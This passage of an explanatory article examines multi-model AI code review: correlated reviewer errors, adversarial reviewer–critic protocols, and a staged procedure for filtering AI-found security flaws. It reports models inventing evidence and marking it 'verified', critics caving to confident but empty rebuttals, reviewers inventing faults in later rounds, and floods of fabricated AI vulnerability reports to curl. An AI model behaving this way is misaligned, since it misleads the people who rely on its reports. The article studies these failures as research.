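| GPT-5-mini solving the problems alone | 61.1% |
| GPT-5-mini "reviewing" an empty stub | 87.0% |

GPT-5-mini did slightly better with no draft to review (last row), so the 33-point gain between the first two rows is not evidence that review helped. A second pair of models showed the same pattern, with 78.1% passing after review of real drafts and 86.0% after review of the stub.

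Ning and colleagues think the stub helps by turning the task into finishing a submission, including the routine code that reads input and prints output. But a weak draft can lead the reviewer to keep a bad structure. Some of the fixes in the Claude and Codex experiment may have been equally routine. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading Codex's program.

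Good drafts can help a weak reviewer, though. When Ning and colleagues swapped the roles in the second pair, GPT-4o-mini passed 26.5% of problems with the stub and 51.6% with drafts by the stronger Gemini Flash. Codex didn't visibly benefit from Claude's drafts, finishing slightly lower with them than with its own. Xiang and colleagues didn't include an empty stub, so we can't tell from their results how much of Codex's improvement came from having a draft to read.

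For a team choosing between the two models, the cost matters more than the mechanism. Claude alone solved 106 problems at about 23 cents each, while Codex writing with Claude reviewing solved 104 at about 44 cents each. The two-problem gap could easily be chance, but it is hard to justify paying about twice as much for no gain. If Codex has to write the code, Claude's review adds 25 cents per problem, or roughly $1.40 for each additional problem solved. Having Codex review its own work costs about 95 cents for each additional problem solved.

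These are also contest problems, each solved by one self-contained program. On a real pull request, the reviewer usually comments and lets the author decide what to change, so a mistaken finding doesn't automatically cause a regression.

### Faults that both reviewers miss

A second model can be useful without being stronger than the first, as long as it misses different faults. Suppose a team's code contains 1,000 faults and each of two reviewers misses 20% of them. The first reviewer misses 200. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second misses 20% of those 200, leaving 40 faults undetected, or 4% of the total.

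If their misses are correlated, more faults get past both. Let m be the share that each reviewer misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. Then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 120 faults get through, three times as many as before. The second reviewer now misses 60% of what the first one missed, although it still misses only 20% of faults overall. A worse reviewer with different blind spots would be a better choice here. If it missed 30% of faults, independently of the first reviewer, only 60 would get through.

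Long before language models existed, engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority's output counts. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran each version on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

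Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four others compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university didn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different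 people to make the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs, and that N-version programming could still work if engineers allowed for shared faults. Supporters of the technique attacked the paper anyway, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Whether the technique works has become a practical question again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce.

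Language models often make the same mistakes as each other, too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

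The 60% measures how often two wrong models give the same answer, so it is not a value for ρ, which describes how often two reviewers miss the same fault. Still, a reviewer that would have made the author's mistake is unlikely to object to it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same error.

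Using a different kind of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that their errors were also correlated.

### Models judging their own work

A model might also go easy on its own work because it prefers that work to others'. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. However, a model that gives its own work higher marks isn't necessarily biased, since the work may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures bias by comparing the model's marks with separate "gold" judgments, which stand in for the true quality of each answer, as hidden tests do for programs.

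*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, whoever wrote them. Checking by a model from another family was often more useful than self-checking, but the benefit was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. Stronger models also seemed to be worse than weaker ones at checking their own solutions and better at checking those from other families.

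*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) found the opposite of self-preference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. When it reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 18 of those 52, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rejected only one. Gemini also caught more of the wrong answers, 85% against 56%, partly because it rejected more solutions overall.

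In this design the reviewer only criticised, and Gemini, as author, decided what to change. Gemini kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections and changed a right answer to a wrong one after the other three. The final score was 58 after self-review and 64 after review by gpt-oss-20b, a gap too small to be conclusive on 100 problems. The comparison also makes gpt-oss-20b look somewhat better than it was, since 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted them as acceptances.

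In the LiveCodeBench experiment, Claude changed the result less often on its own drafts than on Codex's. It fixed 30% of its own wrong drafts and 79% of Codex's, and broke 3% of its own correct drafts and 6% of Codex's. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but so would Claude's wrong drafts being on hard problems. Codex also fixed only three of Claude's ten wrong drafts, which makes the second explanation more likely.

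### Combining reviews from several companies

Some teams collect reviews from several models instead of choosing a single reviewer. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) covers two months of such reviews at one software organisation, involving eight model versions from five companies. For each of 18 pieces of work, two to four models reviewed the code without seeing one another's reports. A person then reconciled the reports, with Claude's help, into a list of 154 confirmed defects.

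No model found more than about 64% of the defects in the code it reviewed, and 87 of the 154 defects (56%) appeared in only one model's report. Stone concludes that a review by a single model is incomplete and recommends using two or three models from different companies.

The first conclusion is sound, and if anything the recall figures are too high. Stone's list consists almost entirely of defects that the models found, so a defect that every model missed isn't on it. The study therefore can't measure the share of defects that all the reviewers missed, which a team needs to know before trusting a result where no reviewer reports a defect.

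The 56% also does not show that different companies' models have independent blind spots, as Stone suggests they may. If two reviewers each caught half of all faults independently, 67% of the faults on their combined list would have been found by only one of them. Stone also had no repeated reviews by the same model, so a second run of the first model might have found many of the extra defects. Claude was one of the reviewers and also helped prepare the answer key, and the data come from one organisation with one codebase.

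Stone's estimate that a second company raises coverage from 34% to 57% of defects needs particular caution because it counts a defect as missed even if the company's model never reviewed the code. Moonshot's Kimi model, for example, found 47 of the 100 defects in the work it reviewed, but the estimate counts this as 47 out of 154.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) avoids two of these problems by planting the errors and repeating the reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. In a fresh context, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found, so together they found 85 and missed 65, or 43%. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed 36%. The correlation between their misses works out at about 0.3.

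Claude and GPT-5.4 missed some of the same problems, but also many different ones. A second review by Claude raised its total only from 56 to 64, whereas adding a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. This was probably partly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer in this experiment, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model. On the code alone, however, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

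Song's study is small, and the records of Claude's reviews can't be checked against the model's raw output. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords. The planted errors were described in Korean while many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

Pooling reviewers' findings also pools their false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions are faulty, and each reviewer catches 80% of the faulty functions and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. One reviewer reports 80 real faults and 45 false ones, a precision of 64%. A second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's adds 16 real faults and about 43 false ones, which lowers the combined precision to 52%. If the two tend to miss the same faults, with a correlation of 0.5, but their false alarms are still independent, the second adds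 only 8 real faults and the same 43 false ones.

A reviewing model from another company can also raise false alarms that the model that wrote the code would not. Song classified 1,995 false findings from the cross-model reviews by keyword, and in 136 of them the reviewer objected that a tool or feature in Claude's work did not exist, probably because the models were trained on different data.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace people in most code review, but concedes that a model family may fail to notice the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. Monperrus therefore proposes that models specialised in cybersecurity do the security review. To catch defects that a single model misses for other reasons, several independent agents, possibly built on different models, would have to agree before a change goes through. Under that rule, a false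 alarm from any one agent would hold up a correct change.

Stone wants a person to check every finding against the source code, and warns that using more models produces more findings to check. The study gives no precision figures, so it doesn't show how much work that would be. In the team's records, Google's Gemini 3.1 invented evidence more often than any other model, including file paths that didn't exist, and labelled it "verified". It also found four real defects that no other model reported.

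## A reviewer and a critic who must cite the code

More reviewers produce more findings to check. Stone wanted a person to check them, but *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses another copy of the model, a critic that looks for faults in the review before the author edits the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played author, reviewer and critic. The reviewer and critic had fresh contexts, but because they were the same model as the author, they probably missed the same kinds of errors.

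### The inner and outer loops

The author writes a complete program, which doesn't change while the reviewer and the critic debate it. The reviewer lists bugs and ends with a verdict, either approving the program or asking for changes. The critic, who has the same material and the review, checks whether every reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees with the review, the reviewer writes a new one. This inner loop ends when the critic agrees or after five rounds.

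In the outer loop, the author edits the program to fix the faults in the agreed review, and the new version goes through a fresh inner loop. The process stops only when the reviewer finds no fault on the first reading and the critic agrees at once. If they approve a program only after an argument, it has to go through another round.

Suppose the reviewer correctly reports that `late_fee` returns −6 for a book brought back three days early, but also wrongly claims that it fails for a book brought back on its due date. The critic can point out that the function correctly returns 0 in the second case. The reviewer then drops that finding, and the author fixes only the real fault. Without the freeze, the author might already have rewritten working code.

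### Results on LiveCodeBench

Qiu and Gill compared six methods on 105 LiveCodeBench tasks, 57 of them rated hard.

| Method | Agents | All 105 tasks | Hard tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One agent reviewing its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

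In MARS, a system published in 2025, three reviewers judge the code separately and a "meta-reviewer" weighs their reports and makes one decision. In their text, Qiu and Gill credit MARS with 85% and 43 hard tasks, but they also put it five percentage points and three hard tasks ahead of the simpler methods, which matches the table.

Adversarial Review passed 91 tasks and MARS, the runner-up, passed 86. Even if the 91 included all 86, so that the methods differed on only five tasks, two equally good methods would split five such tasks this unevenly about 6% of the time. The ten-task lead over a single agent is better evidence that the protocol helps.

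The comparison may also be slightly unfair to MARS. *MARS* (2025) tells the author to revise an answer only if it strongly agrees with the meta-reviewer. Qiu and Gill's prompt tells the author to rewrite the whole program to address the review, so a mistaken review could cause a regression. Regressions might also have cancelled out any fixes in the tests with one or two reviewers.

A protocol with fewer agents isn't necessarily cheaper. Five inner rounds take ten model calls, while a round of MARS takes four, plus any edit. Qiu and Gill emphasise that no method they tested was both cheaper and better than theirs, but this is true of the highest-scoring method whatever it costs.

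### False consensus on SWE-PRBench

The protocol did worse when Qiu and Gill tested the reviews themselves. They used *SWE-PRBench*, which Kumar (2026) built from real pull requests and the comments human reviewers left on them. The model under test comments on a change, and a second model, GPT-5.2, decides which comments match the human ones. Only the inner loop matters here, since nobody edits the code.

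Qiu and Gill scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer makes five comments and one of them matches one of three human comments, precision is 20%, recall is 33% and F1 is 0.25. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a reviewer can't get a good score by flagging everything. With perfect recall and 1% precision, F1 is 0.02.

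On 100 pull requests, the first version of Adversarial Review scored 0.457, the lowest of the four methods tested. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two separate reviewers 0.503. Qiu and Gill describe two of the first version's failures.

In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic accepted all of them and added another speculative bug. A formatting step turned each item into a separate comment. The judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated, and the review scored 0.250.

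In the other case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic objected, raising a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident argument about the file in general and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. That review scored 0.286, while MARS caught the same bug and scored 0.667.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, which is agreement that the evidence doesn't support. The inner loop can end early only when the critic agrees, so the protocol pushes the reviewer and the critic towards agreement. Someone who sees only the final review might take it for the independent judgment of two reviewers.

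Language models have given in to empty rebuttals in other settings too. In an experiment in *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI referee criticised papers and then received confident replies containing no new evidence. It raised its scores for 81% of the papers and lowered none. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes such behaviour largely to training on human feedback, which discourages dissent.

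Telling models to prioritize the truth may not be enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested a prompt meant to make debating models prefer correct answers to agreement, but the models switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as they did without it.

### Three verdicts instead of two

Qiu and Gill changed what the critic and reviewer were allowed to do. The critic had been choosing between "agree" and "disagree", and now had three options:

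- Agree, if every finding is real and nothing is missing.
- Disagree with evidence, by citing code that contradicts a finding.
- Disagree with a concern, if the finding seems doubtful but the critic can't point to code that refutes it.

The critic's verdict determines what the reviewer must do. If the critic agrees, the reviewer keeps every finding. If the critic cites code, the reviewer must revise the finding or drop it. If the critic only has a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the bug, then keep or drop the finding accordingly.

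If the reviewer reports that `late_fee` can be negative, the critic might cite a line in the same change that replaces negative fees with zero. The reviewer would then have to revise or withdraw the finding. If the critic only suspects that another function handles early returns, the reviewer has to look for the code that shows whether it does.

With these instructions, the protocol scored 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. This is encouraging, but Qiu and Gill wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, and they didn't revise the competing methods' prompts in the same way. A fairer test would use new pull requests.

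The lead over two separate reviewers is also only 0.030. If the difference between the two methods' scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 across pull requests, the average difference over 100 pull requests would have a standard error of 0.025, and a lead of 0.030 could easily be chance. The 0.076 improvement over the first version would be harder to dismiss as chance, although the prompts were fitted to this benchmark.

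All these scores depend on a model judge, which is less reliable than running tests. Kumar applied the written criteria to 30 of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 25. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 127 comments that GPT-5.2 had already judged, the two models agreed on 79%. The human comments are also an incomplete answer key, because a reviewer that finds a real bug no person mentioned gets no credit for it, as Qiu and Gill acknowledge.

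The new rules are also less strict than they sound. The revised prompt tells the reviewer to include any missed bug that the critic adds, whatever the critic's verdict. That would have kept the real bug in the review in the second failure, but it could let through a speculative one like the critic's addition in the first. Stone's team found that models sometimes invent evidence, but no program checks that the cited lines exist, and even real lines may not support the claim.

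*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding check. A real finding should stop applying once somebody repairs the fault it reports, but should still apply after an unrelated edit. A verifier trained on this principle distinguished faulty code from its repaired version in 77% of pairs. For `late_fee`, it would compare the original with a version that never returns a negative number.

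### Repairing real repositories

Qiu and Gill also tested the protocol on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent reads an issue and edits the project, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. Claude Code received the protocol as written instructions and decided when to call the reviewer and critic.

Adversarial Review resolved 75.2% of the issues, MARS 72.6% and an agent without review 71.6%. Adversarial Review resolved 18 more issues than the unreviewed agent and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. This test and the one on LiveCodeBench both used the old prompts with two verdicts, so the evidence that requiring citations helps comes only from SWE-PRBench.

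The methods also differed in planning. Under Adversarial Review, the agent had to write a plan covering the root cause, alternatives and risks, and have it reviewed before changing the code. The instructions for the other two methods didn't require a written plan. Some of the 18 extra issues may be due to planning, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the review.

In one case, Adversarial Review repaired a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, where clearing a chart erased its settings for which axis labels to hide. The unreviewed agent and MARS both wrote code to restore the settings afterwards, and both failed the tests. Adversarial Review's reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic caught it. The author then changed the code that erased the settings, and the repair passed.

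The critic was less helpful on an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, that asked for one new option when writing tables. While reviewing the plan, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the table-reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The author added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and the tests failed. The unreviewed agent made a smaller change that passed. Requiring citations might not have helped, because a reviewer can cite real code in support of work that nobody asked for. Qiu and Gill suggest a critic that checks the scope of a change.

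In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified issues that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. The models OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. This matters less when comparing methods that use the same model, but it makes the 75.2% a poor estimate of how well the protocol would work on unfamiliar code.

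### Critics who approve too much

A critic has to recognise bad findings, and language models have been poor at this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, so the researchers could check the models' judgements of that feedback against the experts' labels.

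Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This was hard to see from their overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Out of 1,000 pieces, a judge that accepted 96% of the valid ones and caught 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 907 times, while a judge that accepted everything would be right about 925 times.

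These judges did much the same job as Qiu and Gill's critic. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 findings and half are false. A critic that accepted real and false findings at the same rates as the judges would keep 48 of the 50 real ones and about 37 of the 50 false ones, raising precision only from 50% to 56%. A critic that accepts most findings can therefore leave many false alarms in a review, as in Qiu and Gill's first example.

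Even a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, in which any four judges could reject a piece of feedback. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

The veto still rejects more valid feedback than invalid, because invalid feedback is rare. Out of 1,000 pieces, it would remove about 42 valid ones and 23 invalid ones. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, so a team can't safely copy it to a different task. And no veto can catch an error that every judge accepts, and the judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

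The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a similar bias. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. These models wrongly accepted failures about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one.

A verifier from another model family may be a better filter. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), models flagged 119 of 130 harmless code samples as vulnerable. A verifier from a different family then checked their claims against the code. This reduced the false alarms to 78, still 60% of the harmless samples, and did not turn any correct verdict into a wrong one.

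### More rounds, or more independent reviews

Further rounds of review can increase false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) reused the 30 artefacts from the earlier comparison of Claude and GPT-5.4, each with five planted errors, but had Claude Opus 4.6 do all the reviewing. In one condition, it reviewed each artefact once. In another, it also wrote questions about the artefact, a separate session answered them as the author, and a fresh reviewer read the exchange and reviewed the artefact again.

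| Average per artefact | One review | Second review after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 5 | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| False findings | 5.23 | 8.47 |
| F1 | 0.376 | 0.303 |

The second round added about nine false findings for each new real one, and it added no real ones on half of the artefacts. Song thinks the first round had found the easy errors, and that a reviewer asked for more after that starts to invent them.

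Some reviewers also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the artefact, which Song calls review target drift. In one pilot review, three of the four new findings were about the answers. Telling reviewers not to criticise the conversation reduced the average number of false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5.

Song's scoring somewhat overstates the harm from a second review, because it counts repeated reports of the same real error against precision. Without the repeats, the F1 calculated from the average counts is about 0.41 for one review and 0.37 for two, so one review is still better, but by a smaller margin.

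Song's result suggests a problem with Qiu and Gill's stopping rule, which repeats reviews until one finds nothing, because a reviewer under pressure to find faults may never approve a correct program. The result doesn't show that their inner loop makes reviews worse, since Song tested one model on planted errors, and the second round could add findings but had no critic to remove them.

In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,269 review tasks from real pull requests that had gone through several rounds of review. The models did worse as the rounds accumulated, partly because they forgot earlier defects or confused resolved problems with new ones.

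Song got better results by running three separate reviews and keeping only the findings that at least two of them reported. This raised F1 to 0.393, only slightly better than a single review despite taking three times the work, but better than the second round of questions.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared a vote with a procedure closer to Qiu and Gill's. In that procedure, two models proposed quotations bearing on a claim. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the source, and an auditor judged what it established without knowing how the proposer had interpreted it. If no quotation passed, the procedure gave no verdict.

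A small model judging alone was right on 186 of 300 claims. Letting the procedure overrule the model whenever the procedure reached a verdict raised this to 195. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority answer gave 196, at about the same cost. Code review may be different, but Qiu and Gill didn't test a vote. Their two-reviewer baseline gave the author everything either reviewer reported, including false alarms.

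## The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

False findings do the most damage when they go to people who didn't ask for a review. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay anyone who reported a real security flaw in it. During 2025 and early 2026, they received a flood of reports generated with language models. Many of them described flaws that didn't exist but looked plausible enough that somebody had to investigate. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), curl confirmed fewer than 5% of the reports.

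Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, confirms in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports led the project to end its payments on 1 February 2026. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out any reward.

The reports then improved quickly. By April, curl was confirming 15% to 16% of them, about the same share as before AI, and receiving twice as many as in 2025. By October, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop*, invented reports had practically disappeared, and the maintainers were struggling with the number of accurate ones. That month they began asking people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public so that anyone could help assess them. Stenberg (2026) describes this in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* as part of a "survival strategy" for an overloaded team.

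Abhinav Agarwal's study dates from the period when false reports were the main problem. Over 31 days, Agarwal used language models to search for flaws in seven targets, including encryption libraries and compilers, and tried to reject false reports before any maintainer saw them.

### Ten reviewers and one test run

OpenSSL is an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. Agarwal's first campaign on it used more than 80 agents. Ten of them reviewed one suspected flaw, and all ten confirmed it, including an arbiter that ran on a stronger model. Agarwal sometimes writes that all 80 endorsed the flaw, but in the detailed account only these ten did.

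The suspected flaw was a padding oracle in the code that handles CMS, a format for encrypted messages. To send such a message, a program picks a random content key and encrypts the message with it. It then pads the content key with extra bytes in a set pattern and encrypts the result with the recipient's public key. The recipient's program decrypts the padded key, checks the pattern, strips off the padding and uses the content key to decrypt the message.

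An attacker who intercepts a message can alter its encrypted key and send the altered version, called a probe, to the recipient's program. Most probes decrypt to bytes without the right pattern, but a few match it by chance. If the program's response shows which ones matched, each response reveals a little about the original key. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker who collects enough of these responses can decrypt the original key. Cryptographers call such a program an oracle because the attacker can learn from its responses, as a reviewer learns from a test run.

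All ten reviewers wrongly assumed that valid padding meant the program had recovered the real content key. If that were true, a probe with valid padding would produce a readable message and any other probe would produce an error, so the attacker could tell them apart. But only the original encrypted key yields the real content key. A probe that has valid padding by luck contains some other key, and with that key the message fails a later authenticity check.

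| Encrypted key sent | Padding | Content key recovered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Valid | The right one | Message decrypts |
| A lucky probe | Valid | A wrong one | Failure |
| Any other probe | Invalid | None | Failure |

The attacker already knows that the original is valid, so only the last two rows matter, and the attacker can't tell them apart. Another agent, working in a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with a wrong key returned identical values, so the flaw didn't exist.

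Ten endorsements would be overwhelming evidence if the reviewers made their mistakes independently. Suppose that one in five suspected flaws is real, and that a reviewer endorses 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. One endorsement raises the chance that a suspected flaw is real from 20% to about 53%, and ten independent endorsements would raise it to almost 100%. If all ten reviewers rely on the same assumption and therefore always agree, the chance stays at about 53%.

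Agarwal saw a similar mistake with wolfSSL, another encryption library. Three agents read the same passage of a specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. An agent running a stronger model, which hadn't seen their work, caught the error.

Agarwal concludes that unanimity alone should not raise confidence. This is slightly overstated, since even one endorsement is evidence if reviewers endorse real flaws more often than false ones. But agreement among ten copies of a model may provide little more evidence than one copy's endorsement.

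### Refute-or-Promote

After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal made a test run mandatory and gradually developed a procedure called Refute-or-Promote. Several agents first search for candidate flaws. Each gets a different part of the program and different background material, such as past vulnerabilities or a list of heavily edited files, and has to explain why its own candidate might be harmless. The candidates then go through four stages:

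1. One agent argues that the candidate is a real vulnerability, and two argue that it isn't. The two opponents see only the claim, not the advocate's reasoning. The candidate survives if neither opponent can refute it from the code and the advocate can describe a plausible attack.
2. Two advocates and three opponents argue about it again. One agent on each side has the full record so far, and one on each side starts without it. The remaining opponent runs on a stronger model and gets a selective summary.
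3. An agent tries to demonstrate the flaw in running code, on a rented cloud machine if necessary. Other agents then challenge its severity score.
4. A model from another family gets a short summary and some places in the code to start from, then makes its own critique. If it refutes only part of the finding, the finding goes back to an earlier stage.

Agarwal reviews whatever is left before it goes to the maintainers, and can overrule the agents at any point.

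Suppose the candidate is that borrowers can make money from the library by returning books early. The advocate would argue that `late_fee` returns −6 and that the billing page subtracts six dollars from what the borrower owes. An opponent would look for code that ignores negative fees. In the third stage, an agent would return a book early in a test copy of the system and check the borrower's balance.

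Unlike Qiu and Gill's reviewer and critic, Agarwal's agents don't have to agree, which removes one cause of false consensus. In the first stage, a single refutation based on the code is enough to reject a candidate, however persuasive the advocate is.

A candidate that no test has confirmed can still go on to the fourth stage, with a flag, if the theoretical case for it is strong. But Agarwal's rule is that it can't go to the maintainers without confirmation.

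### How much a fresh context helps

Like the Claude Code team, Agarwal relies on reviewers that haven't seen the author's reasoning. As evidence that this helps, Agarwal cites an experiment in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). The experiment used the same 30 artefacts and 150 planted errors as Song's other studies, and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every artefact three times under each of four conditions.

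| What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the artefact, in a fresh session | 0.286 |
| The session in which Claude wrote the artefact | 0.271 |
| The artefact and the original request, in a fresh session | 0.238 |
| The writing session and a first review | 0.217 |

The review in the fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004). It did only slightly better than a single review in the old session, and a difference of that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.26). The experiment therefore supports starting a new session for a second review, but it doesn't establish that a fresh reviewer beats an author who checks the work once.

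Agarwal cites a stronger result, a significant advantage for the fresh session over a single same-session review (p = 0.008). That result comes from the first version of Song's paper, which tested only the first of the three runs. Song later found that in one run of same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Nobody could confirm that Claude had produced those descriptions, so Song excluded the run. If it had been included, the fresh session's lead over all three alternatives would have been significant.

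Language also confounds the comparison, because Claude wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh-session reviews in English. Song's scoring program may again have missed some correct findings written in English, but Claude may also review better in English.

Agarwal's opponents see very little besides the claim, and the evidence for that choice is even weaker. In Song's table, fresh reviewers did better when they didn't see the original request, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). When Song later tried models from other companies, hiding the request raised F1 by two or three points for two Gemini models and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. None of these reviewers was told to refute a particular claim.

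A fresh context also can't supply facts that the reviewer has no way to check. Song had one new session review a draft of the paper itself. It found 15 errors but missed that seven of the paper's 15 references had wrong or invented author names. Another session, focused on verifying the references, caught them.

### What Agarwal's results show

The agents proposed about 171 security flaws, and Agarwal counts about 135 of them, or 79%, as rejected in review. Two later campaigns, on wolfSSL and the colour-management library lcms2, applied the settled rules more uniformly and rejected 25 of 30 candidates. Four findings received CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Two were in libfuse, a library for building file systems, one was in lcms2, and one was in OpenSSL. The whole project cost about $250 in subscription fees, not counting Agarwal's time.

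A high rejection rate doesn't show that a procedure is accurate, since one that rejected everything would score 100%. Maintainers care about how many of the roughly 36 surviving candidates were real. Agarwal lists at least 13 security outcomes: the four CVEs, eight fixes that maintainers merged without a CVE, and at least one failure to comply with a government encryption standard. Some of the other survivors were still under review. If each outcome corresponds to one candidate, precision could therefore be anywhere from about a third to nearly 100%.

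The figures for the stages are slightly inconsistent. Agarwal estimates that the first stage rejected 63% of candidates and the second rejected 42% of the rest, which would leave about 37 of the 171 (171 × 0.37 × 0.58). Since about 36 survived to the end, the last two stages could have rejected only about one, yet Agarwal attributes about five rejections to the fourth stage alone. This is partly because some campaigns added new candidates along the way. Agarwal also assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, and nobody else checked the assignments.

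Without reliable figures for each stage, it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure are worth including. Agarwal did not run an ablation, which would have tested the procedure with one part removed at a time. Perhaps the test run and a single opponent would have done nearly as well as the full set of agents.

Some direct evidence supports using a critic from another model family. On libfuse, Codex found mistakes in three of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved, as well as three bugs that the agents had missed. According to Agarwal, further Claude agents hadn't caught these problems, so Codex was probably adding more than just another review. But with only 19 fixes, the true share of approved fixes that are wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 40%.

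The CVEs are weaker evidence for the procedure than they seem. Agarwal contrasts two OpenSSL campaigns. The first produced no CVEs. The second, which began on 29 March 2026 under the improved procedure, produced CVE-2026-34183, a flaw that lets an attacker exhaust a program's memory. But according to an OpenSSL security advisory (2026), Agarwal reported this flaw on 18 March, so the second campaign didn't find it unless one of the dates is wrong.

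The two libfuse CVEs came before the procedure was final. In *RingWraith*, a write-up of those bugs, Agarwal describes reviewing code by hand and guiding a model through the program's error-handling code. Much of the credit may belong to an expert who knows where to look. The choice of target also matters, since a far larger group of agents found no CVEs in the Chrome browser. Nobody has yet repeated the study with a different operator.

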